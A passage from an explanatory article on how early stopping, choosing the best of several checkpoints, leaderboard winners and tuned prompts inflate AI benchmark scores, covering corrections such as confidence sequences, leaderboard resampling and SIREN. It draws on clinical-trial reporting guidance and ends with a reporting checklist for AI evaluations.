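| Right or wrong | 59–84% | 0.6 points |
| Ratings from 0 to 10 | 57–92% | 0.1 points |
| Continuous | 93–97% | 1.1 points |

The largest difference in any evaluation was 2.2 points. Pilditch also pooled the differences between the full and shortened runs and found an average shift of +0.03 points, with a 97% interval from −0.2 to +0.3 points.

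The pooled figure can understate the error from stopping early, because it compares scores only on questions that the shortened run reached and leaves out any error from the rest. In the high-scoring continuous evaluation, the shortened run covered 100 of the 200 questions. Its score differed from the full run's by 2.2 points overall, but by only 0.3 points on the questions they shared.

The three evaluations with right-or-wrong scores also carry only about 5% of the weight in the pooled figure, judging by the published intervals, because their differences are the most uncertain. For two of them, and for one evaluation with ratings, the difference was too uncertain for Pilditch to call the full and shortened runs equivalent. The differences in the table are a better guide than the pooled figure for a team deciding whether to use optstop. They are small enough for many purposes, but not for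 separating two models that are 1 point apart.

None of this is evidence about runs that stop because the score looks good, since the test included no rule like the 14-point boundary. Apart from the safeguard near zero, optstop doesn't check whether a score is high or which model is ahead, so lucky and unlucky runs end at about the same point. To test a score-triggered rule with Pilditch's method, a researcher could let two models finish the same questions, replay the answers in many random orders, and record the lead whenever the rule would have ended the run.

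### What the interval leaves out

Pilditch justifies optstop partly by the stopping rule principle, under which a posterior doesn't depend on why data collection ended. But a posterior can be wrong even without early stopping. In a separate simulation of right-or-wrong scores with a fixed number of questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

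The set-up of the simulation suggests why. The questions varied in difficulty, and the model attempted each one ten times. With the settings Pilditch chose, the variation in difficulty added as much variance to the average score as chance in the individual attempts did. The program's interval is for the average success rate on the questions asked, so it accounts for chance in the attempts but not in which questions came up. The true standard error is therefore √2 times the one the interval uses. A 94% interval extends 1.88 of its own standard errors each way, which is 1.33 true standard errors and corresponds to a coverage of 82%.

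A narrow interval from optstop therefore shows how well the model does on these particular questions. If the benchmark is meant to represent a wider range of questions, the uncertainty is larger, and repeating the same questions won't reduce it.

The order of the questions can also bias the score. Suppose a model passes 80% of the first hundred questions in a benchmark and 60% of the second hundred, because the easy ones come first. A run that stops halfway will give a score of about 80% when the model's rate on the whole benchmark is 70%, even though the score didn't influence the decision to stop. Pilditch therefore requires a random order. The evaluation software that optstop works with can shuffle the questions but doesn't by default, and the nine evaluations used a single fixed order.

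Pilditch later replayed the recorded answers in 15 random orders for each evaluation. For right-or-wrong and continuous scores, the estimates varied little, with a standard deviation below 0.6 points. For ratings, the shuffled runs stopped sooner, with savings of 96% to 97%, compared with 57% to 92% in the original order.

### Intervals that allow stopping at any time

An ordinary 95% interval is guaranteed to contain the true value 95% of the time only if the team chooses the number of questions in advance. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, point out that this guarantee can fail when the team uses the results to decide when to stop. In the running example, the ordinary interval contains B's true lead in only 31% of the runs that stop early.

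A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one computed after each question. At the 95% level, in at least 95% of runs every interval in the series contains the true value, so the team can check after every question and stop whenever it likes.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a simple version for scores between 0 and 1. It divides the permitted error δ among all possible looks, with a share for the look after n questions of

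δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

These shares add up to δ however long the run continues. The interval after n questions is then

average score ± √(ln(2/δₙ) / (2n))

With δ = 0.05, this gives ±26 points after 100 questions, while an ordinary interval for a pass rate is at most ±10. Most of the extra width comes from dividing the permitted error among so many looks, since the same formula would give ±14 with the whole 5% allotted to a single look. Asiaee also tested a version that adapts to how much the scores vary, and it needed 10 to 30 times less data to certify a result.

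A standard confidence sequence for bell-shaped errors gives the gap between two models a margin of ±15 points after 100 questions, if the team tunes it to be narrow at that point. Suppose model B's true lead is 5 points. If a run stops there with B ahead by 16 points, the interval runs from about 1 to 31 points, which contains the true lead. The interval contains the true lead in about 97% of early stops.

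That figure isn't guaranteed, because the 95% applies to all runs, not to early stops alone. If A and B were equally good, only about one run in 390 would stop early, but the interval would miss the true value in nearly half of those. These misses are well within the 5% permitted across all runs.

A confidence sequence also does not correct the estimate at its centre. In Asiaee's version, that estimate is the ordinary running average, and the proof that it is unbiased assumes the number of questions was fixed in advance. The average lead in runs that stop early would still be 16.0 points, which is 11 points too high, so the confidence sequence does not help a reader who remembers only the headline number.

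### Rankings checked many times

A team comparing several models may want to stop testing when the ranking looks settled. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated this with six equally accurate models and 200 checks. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% made at least one false claim about the ranking in 30% to 51% of runs.

Their replacement treats evidence as the winnings of an imaginary gambler. He starts with 1 unit and bets a fixed fraction of his money on each question that B will outscore A. If B is no better than A, the bets are fair at best, and the chance that he ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, however often anyone checks the results. Nobody knows the ideal fraction beforehand, so the method averages the winnings of five gamblers who bet between 3% and 50%.

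Suppose B leads by 16 points after 100 questions because B alone was right on 22 of them and A alone was right on 6. The five gamblers who bet on B now have an average of about 30 units, which is enough to rule out A being better. To rule out the two models being equal as well, the average of the bets on B and the opposite bets on A must reach 20, and it is about 15. The team therefore can't yet claim that B is better, although it could have stopped under the boundary of 2.797 standard errors. The betting standard is stricter because it allows the team to look after every question instead of once.

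With more models, the method lists every possible ranking, including ties, and discards those that the bets contradict. It reports only what is true in all the remaining rankings. The team can stop testing a model once they know, for example, that it isn't among the best three. For a fixed benchmark, the guarantee again requires asking the questions in random order.

Hsu and Shekhar relax that requirement for a single model by choosing questions deliberately and correcting for how likely each one was to be chosen. They use the records of earlier models to predict which questions will be most informative. In their experiments, choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better than the more elaborate rules.

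### The best of several finished runs

A team can finish every run and still exaggerate its result by publishing only the best score. Suppose it saves ten versions of a model during training, called *checkpoints*, and all ten are equally good. Chance alone decides which scores highest, and the published score will probably be too high. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*.

To calculate the average overstatement, measure each checkpoint's luck in standard errors. The chance that all k checkpoints have luck below x is Φ(x)ᵏ. The slope of this function shows how often the best luck takes each value, so

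average luck of the best = ∫ x × k × φ(x) × Φ(x)ᵏ⁻¹ dx

Multiplying by the standard error gives the overstatement in points. The table assumes a standard error of 2 points and independent errors.

| Number of equal candidates | Average luck of the best | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 points |

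The first few candidates add most of the exaggeration. Going from 1 to 10 candidates adds 3.1 points, while going from 10 to 100 adds only 1.9. A team that reports the best of only a handful of checkpoints will therefore still tend to exaggerate its score.

The overstatement is smaller if the candidates really differ, because the best one then often wins on merit. For two candidates with a true gap of d and independent errors with standard error s, it is

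√2 × s × φ(d / (√2 × s))

This gives 1.1 points when the candidates are equal and 0.4 points when one is better by 4.

The overstatement is also smaller when the checkpoints share questions. If all ten answer the same questions, an easy set raises every score together, and that shared luck doesn't affect which one wins. If the errors in any two checkpoints' scores have a correlation of r, the overstatement is √(1 − r) times the figure in the table. For ten candidates, a correlation of 0.5 reduces it from 3.1 points to 2.2, and 0.9 reduces it to 1.0. Checkpoints from the same training run often give similar answers, so their correlation may be high.

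Counting every problem solved in at least one run can give an even higher score than reporting the best run. Suppose a benchmark has 60 very hard problems, and a model has a 0.5% chance of solving each one in a single run. On average, one run solves 0.3 problems, the best of 20 runs solves 1.6, and the 20 runs together solve 5.7 different problems. The last figure is a fair count of what the model has ever solved, but someone who plans to run it once should expect 0.3.

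### Leaderboard winners

The winner's curse also affects public leaderboards, where the candidates come from different developers. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much the curse inflates the top score on 14 benchmarks. With early stopping, a large group of unselected runs dilutes the bias, but leaderboards have no such group because every leaderboard has a winner.

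Their correction replays the competition on random samples of the benchmark's tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, it works like this:

1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and rank all the models on them.
2. Take the winner's score on this sample and subtract the same model's score on all 500 tasks.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
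4. Multiply by √(268/500), because chance matters less with 500 tasks than with 268, and subtract the result from the published top score.

Each draw selects a task and includes every model's result on it, which preserves the correlation between models. The samples are smaller than the benchmark because the gaps on the published leaderboard are partly luck, and full-size samples would reproduce them as if they were entirely real. In a smaller sample, random variation is larger relative to those gaps, so closely matched models change places more often.

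The table below gives the results for five of the benchmarks. The last column gives the number of models whose plausible ranks overlap enough with the leader's to form one group.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Corrected | Models in the leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7 | 71.2 | 9 |
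| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 5 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 |

The 14 corrections ranged from 0.09 points for WildBench to 3.86 points for LiveBench's instruction-following tasks, and seven exceeded 1 point. Small benchmarks are the most prone to exaggerated scores, and halving the exaggeration takes about four times as many tasks.

On SWE-bench Verified, the correction of 0.9 points is much smaller than the simple table would suggest. A score of 79.2% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the best score from 13 equally good, independent models would be about 3 points too high. The exaggeration is smaller here because the real models were tested on the same tasks and aren't all equally good. Still, 0.9 points is a lot on this leaderboard, where seven of the 13 increases in the record in 2025 were smaller than that.

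Xu and colleagues tested the correction by splitting each benchmark in half at random, choosing the winner on one half and scoring it again on the other. The correction reduced the winner's average error across the benchmarks from 2.4 points to 0.7. Half a benchmark has about 1.4 times the bias of a whole one, so 2.4 points is an overestimate for the published leaderboards. In a simulation based on SWE-bench Verified, where the true scores were known, the correction reduced the average bias from 1.4 points to 0.2. The typical error of a single winner's score fell much less, from 2.0 points to 1.6, because the correction doesn't remove random error.

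The correction can also subtract too much. When Xu and colleagues simulated two models whose true scores differed by 10 points on 500 tasks, the winner's true bias was less than 0.01 points, but the method subtracted 0.18. This is a minor drawback on a close leaderboard, where the correction is most useful. A team with a clear winner gains little from the correction.

### Prompts tuned on the benchmark

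A developer can also try many prompts and report only the best score. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied programs that search for good prompts automatically. They tuned 11 openly available models on mathematics and law questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, using two of these programs and four search budgets. After each search, they fixed a shortlist of prompts and compared several ways of reporting the result on a separate set of questions.

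The naive method is to score every prompt on the shortlist and report the highest score. SIREN instead splits the questions in half at random ten times. In each split, it uses one half to weight the prompts, giving better prompts more weight, and the other half to score them. It then reports the weighted average over all ten splits. No question is used for both weighting and scoring in the same split, so a prompt's luck on the first half can't inflate its score on the second.

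Zhang and colleagues compared both methods with a common reference score. Each row below averages 44 combinations of model and search budget.

| Subject and search program | Best prompt's score | Best prompt, scored on held-out halves | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
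| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

The reference score comes from SIREN's own weighting rule, applied to the same answers with 100,000 splits instead of ten. The best prompt's score is 1 to 3 points above this reference, while SIREN's is hardly above it. Since SIREN and the reference differ only in the number of splits, their closeness shows mainly that ten splits are enough.

The weighting rule also gives higher-scoring prompts only slightly more weight. A prompt's weight is proportional to e raised to the power of its score, and scores run from 0 to 1. If one prompt scores 30% and another 25%, their weights are 51% and 49%. SIREN as used here is therefore close to a plain average over the shortlist, so part of the gap in the second column is there because the best prompt really is better than the average one.

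The third column also shows the best prompt's score, but that prompt is chosen on one half of the questions and scored on the other half. Subtracting this score from the one in the second column leaves 0.7 to 0.9 points in all four rows, a rough estimate of how much luck inflated the best prompt's score. The estimate is probably a little high, since choosing on half the questions picks a slightly worse prompt.

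The distinction can change a decision. Zhang and colleagues also asked whether tuning had improved on the default prompt. The best prompt's score gave the right answer in 109 of 176 cases when measured against their reference, and SIREN did so in 167. One of the best score's supposed mistakes concerned the model Yi-1.5 on mathematics, with the second-smallest search budget. The default prompt scored 19.6% and the best tuned prompt 21.4%, but the reference was only 19.3%, so the table marks "tuning helped" as wrong. The best prompt still scored 21.1% on held-out halves. A developer would therefore have been right to think that tuning had helped if they planned to use that prompt, but not if they planned to pick from the shortlist almost at random.

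### How often evaluations stop on a good score

Nobody seems to have measured how often AI evaluations end because the score looks good. Khosravi and Huo write that evaluators stop a run early when the ranking seems clear and extend it when two models are close, but they offer no data. Asiaee describes a similar habit among researchers who study the inner workings of models, who may look at the results after 100, 500 or 1,000 tests before deciding whether to continue. Pilditch, however, describes a fixed number of attempts per question as common practice, which would leave little opportunity for early stopping.

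These descriptions come from people who know the field, and each may be true of some laboratories, but they can't support an estimate of how much early stopping has inflated published AI scores. The STOPIT researchers could count truncated clinical trials because the reports disclosed that the trials had stopped early. A report on an AI evaluation may give only the number of questions asked, not the number planned, so readers can't tell whether the run was cut short.

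The evidence on choosing among finished results is much better, because the full set of scores is sometimes public. Xu and colleagues could recalculate the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard from the results on individual tasks, but they could correct only for choosing among the models on the leaderboard. If a developer tried ten versions and submitted one, the other nine scores don't appear there, and the correction to the submitted score is too small.

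## Planning and reporting a run that may stop early

A team can prevent much of the exaggeration by deciding, before it asks the first question, when to look at the results and what to do if they cross the stopping boundary. Most of these choices require extra questions, so the team has to weigh accuracy against expense.

### When to look

In the running example, the team checks the results after 100 of 200 questions, and the runs that stop there have an average lead of 16.0 points when B's true lead is 5. Suppose the team instead plans 800 questions and checks after 400, with the boundary still at 2.797 standard errors. The standard error at the check is then 2.5 points, so a lead of 7 points is enough to stop. About 21% of runs stop there, and their average lead is 8.4 points, which is 3.4 points too high, compared with 11 points too high under the original plan.

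A run that stops early now takes 400 questions instead of 100, and the average across all runs rises from 196 questions to 715. The team may have needed the larger plan anyway, because a 200-question run would detect a 5-point lead only 29% of the time, compared with about 80% for an 800-question run.

The improvement comes from having more questions at the first look, not from the larger total. If the team planned 800 questions but looked after 100 with the same boundary, runs that stopped early would again show an average lead of 16.0 points. The early look would also save fewer questions than the later one, because only one run in 28 would stop there and the average run would take 775 questions. It would save more only if B's true lead were above about 15 points, and a team expecting a lead that large would hardly need to plan 800 questions.

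Waiting until 400 slightly worsens the average over all runs, from 5.2 points to 5.4, because more runs stop early. For most readers, more accurate reports of stopped runs are worth that increase. The minimum of 250 events suggested for some heart-disease trials has the same purpose as a later first look. A team that doesn't need to stop on a good result can avoid nearly all the bias by using precision-based stopping.

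### Confirmation on fresh questions

A team that wants an early decision can keep its look at 100 questions and, if B crosses the boundary, ask both models another 100. The new questions did not affect the decision, so B's lead on them averages the true 5 points, even if B was lucky on the first 100. The table compares the plans when the true lead is 5 points. The last two columns cover only runs that crossed the boundary at the look, and the typical error is again the root mean squared error.

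| Plan | Questions if B crosses | Average questions, all runs | Average reported lead | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look at 100 of 200, then stop | 100 | 196 | 16.0 | 11.1 |
| Look at 400 of 800, then stop | 400 | 715 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| Look at 100, ask 100 fresh questions, pool all 200 | 200 | 200 | 10.5 | 6.1 |
| Look at 100, ask 100 fresh questions, report only those | 200 | 200 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
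| Look at 100, ask 300 fresh questions, report only those | 400 | 207 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

Confirming a result with 300 fresh questions adds only 11 questions to the average run, because so few runs need it. In a run that crosses the stopping threshold, confirmation uses the same number of questions as a stop at 400 and gives a more accurate estimate. But a look at 100 questions detects only 3.6% of 5-point leads, so confirmation doesn't make up for planning too few questions to find them.

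With 100 fresh questions, the standard error is 5 points and the 95% interval extends about 10 points each way. About one confirmation in six will put model A ahead, even though B is better. The team should decide beforehand what it will do in that case. Repeating the confirmation until B wins would again select for a lucky result.

Pooling the first hundred questions with the fresh hundred brings back half the exaggeration, but it gives every run 200 questions whether or not it stopped at the look, so the average over all runs is exactly 5 points. Reporting only the fresh questions lowers that average to 4.8, because the stopped runs' overestimates no longer offset the completed runs' underestimates. Pooling also has the smaller typical error if B's true lead is above about 8 points, because the first hundred questions then exaggerate less. But a team that knew the lead was that large wouldn't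 need the estimate, and the fresh questions are unbiased whatever the lead is.

The questions must be new to both models. If the team reused the same hundred, any advantage a model got by chance from the choice of questions would remain. On a fixed benchmark, the team can set aside a random subset of questions for confirmation before the run begins.

### Results that arrive after the decision

Sometimes results keep arriving after a team stops a run. Statisticians call such late data *overrunning*. For example, if human graders are still marking 20 answers when the team stops at 100, adding those 20 lowers the average lead among early stops from 16.0 points to 14.1.

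Late results can also push a run's lead back below the boundary. If B leads by exactly 14 points after 100 questions and by one question in the next 20, its overall lead is 12.5 points, or 2.74 standard errors, just short of the 2.797 the rule required.

The decision to stop can still stand. The boundary limits false positives at the planned look, and the late answers can't raise that error rate unless the team treats them as another chance to cross the boundary. The estimate should use all 120 answers, because the last 20 are the only ones the stopping rule didn't select. The team should state in its plan that the decision and the estimate will use different data. Otherwise, it could look at the late answers first and include them only if they raise the estimate.

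The late answers may also differ from the rest. If the hardest tasks take longest, the first hundred to finish will contain too many easy ones. The team can avoid this by fixing a random order in advance and waiting for the first hundred tasks in that order to finish.

Medical trials have a similar delay when investigators choose treatments based on an early sign of benefit and measure the main outcome later. Robertson and colleagues report that continuing to follow the patients and repeating the analysis at the planned end markedly reduces the bias in such trials.

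A team may also stop comparing the models on one measure while still collecting data on another. *Communicating results in trials with multiple hypotheses or adaptive design features* recommends a *repeated confidence interval* for the unfinished measure. This interval is wider than an ordinary one because it uses the boundary for that look instead of the usual 1.96 standard errors. In at least 95% of runs, the intervals at all the planned looks contain the true value, whether or not the run stops.

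In the paper's invented cancer trial, the treatment had crossed its boundary for slowing the disease, but the investigators planned further analyses of survival. The hazard ratio for survival was 0.67. The ordinary confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.96 seems to establish a benefit, but the repeated confidence interval of 0.39 to 1.16 does not, because it includes 1.

The repeated interval is also useful for a measure that has crossed its boundary. For a run that stopped with a 16-point lead, it extends 14 points each way, from 2 to 30. If B's true lead is 5 points, the repeated interval contains it in 93% of early stops, compared with 31% for the ordinary interval. But like a confidence sequence, it is still centred on the exaggerated estimate.

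### Guidance for clinical trials

Drug regulators have long asked trial sponsors to address this bias. In its 2019 guidance on adaptive designs, quoted by Robertson and colleagues, the FDA asks sponsors to plan estimates and confidence intervals that account for the stopping rule, and to use them when reporting results. It also says that sponsors who report a naive estimate should evaluate how biased it could be and warn readers accordingly.

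The CONSORT extension for adaptive designs, a reporting checklist published in 2020, is less demanding. It asks researchers to describe how they estimated the effect and to disclose when they used a naive method. It also encourages them to discuss the bias and imprecision that could result.

ICH has published its E20 guideline only as a draft. It went out for consultation on 25 June 2025, and *ICH E20 Draft Guideline on Adaptive Design for Clinical Trials* (2025) gives 30 November 2025 as the EU deadline for comments. *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, an account of the June 2026 assembly by the Swiss drug regulator Swissmedic, lists only one guideline adopted as final, and it isn't E20. The next assembly is due on 17 and 18 November 2026.

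Under FDA guidance and the ICH draft, the main estimate should generally have little or no bias, even if that makes it more variable, according to *Communicating results in trials with multiple hypotheses or adaptive design features*. But neither document distinguishes conditional from unconditional bias, so a sponsor could follow both by reporting the stage-wise median-unbiased estimate, even though it makes no adjustment when a trial stops at the first look.

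### What trials report in practice

In one review, only three of 46 early-stopped trials disclosed a correction. Robertson and colleagues note that 28 of the 46 stopped for futility, where the bias matters less, and only ten for benefit. That makes the finding less damning, but in a second review, of 19 cancer trials that stopped early, none had adjusted its hazard ratio.

Robertson and colleagues also searched for other trials that adapted to their own results, published from 2000 to May 2022.

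| Type of trial | Trials with results | Reported an adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Several treatments, with weaker ones dropped along the way | 22 | 2 |
| More patients assigned to the treatment that is doing better | 17 | 0 |
| Enrolment narrowed to patients who seem to benefit | 3 | 0 |

They suggest several reasons for this, besides the shortage of software. Many researchers assume the bias is negligible, sometimes without checking, and may not know about the alternatives. For some complex designs, no adjusted estimate exists. The search ended three years before the ICH draft appeared, so it can't show whether the draft has had any effect. But *Communicating results in trials with multiple hypotheses or adaptive design features*, published in 2026, still describes unadjusted results as common practice.

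Robertson and colleagues ask investigators to choose a primary adjusted estimate in advance and report it beside the naive one, so that nobody can pick the most flattering figure afterwards. They deliberately don't recommend one estimator for every trial. Their example of good practice is TAO, a trial of the drug otamixaban for patients with acute heart problems. Its investigators simulated the naive and median-unbiased estimates, found that the median-unbiased estimate had consistently less bias and about the same mean squared error, and chose it before they had results.

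They also advise investigators to decide which kind of bias matters for their design. Unconditional bias is important for a trial with planned looks, while conditional bias is more relevant when only the winning treatment goes forward and people want to know how good it is. A laboratory that publishes only its successful comparisons is closer to the second case, even if each comparison had a properly planned look.

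The bias depends on the true effect, which is unknown, so Robertson and colleagues suggest reporting the bias and the chance of stopping early for a range of plausible true effects.

### A reporting list for AI evaluations

It is unclear whether any AI evaluation standard or laboratory policy from 2025 or 2026 requires developers to disclose why a run ended. Developers can adopt the practices from clinical trials without waiting for such a requirement. The list below is filled in for a run of the example that stopped after 100 questions and was followed by a confirmation run.

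| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Planned size | 200 questions in random order |
| Looks | One planned, after 100 questions; one taken |
| Stopping rule | Stop if B leads by at least 2.797 standard errors (14 points) |
| Who applied it | An engineer outside B's development team, the only person who could see the running score |
| Outcome | Stopped after 100 questions |
| Other runs | One, abandoned after 40 questions because the software kept timing out; B led by 2.5 points |
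| Naive estimate | 16 points |
| Adjusted estimate | 9.4 points (penalised estimate, chosen before the run) |
| Valid interval | 2 to 30 points (95% repeated confidence interval) |
| Possible exaggeration | 11, 7 or 3 points on average if the true lead is 5, 10 or 15; the chance of stopping would be 4%, 21% or 58% |
| Confirmation | 100 fresh questions, planned in advance: B led by 7 points (95% interval −3 to 17) |

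The team should put the 7 points in its headline, because that figure isn't affected by the selection that produced the 16. Its interval includes zero, so the team still has only a rough idea of how much better B is. This doesn't overturn the choice of B, which was based on the planned look.

Without a confirmation run, the headline should give the adjusted estimate and the interval, with the naive estimate beside them. The entry should name the method behind each figure. *Communicating results in trials with multiple hypotheses or adaptive design features* points out that people use "adjusted confidence interval" in different senses, so a reader can't tell from the phrase alone what the interval guarantees.

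The entry for other runs matters because, with a true lead of 5 points, ten separate attempts have a 31% chance of producing at least one early stop. The scores of abandoned runs also let a reader judge the stated reasons for abandoning them. A software fault is a more convincing reason if B was ahead at the time than if B was losing.

Someone independent of the developers should apply the stopping rule, because a developer who watches the score can take extra looks without recording them. Clinical trials usually give interim results to a separate monitoring committee for this reason. A small team could have a script check the score at the planned point and report only whether to continue.

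A team that stopped without a written rule can't calculate the penalised estimate or the repeated interval. It can still disclose why it stopped and, as far as anyone remembers, how many times it checked the results. It can also report a confidence sequence. The simplest remedy is to test on new questions and estimate performance from those alone, because that estimate doesn't depend on why the first run ended.
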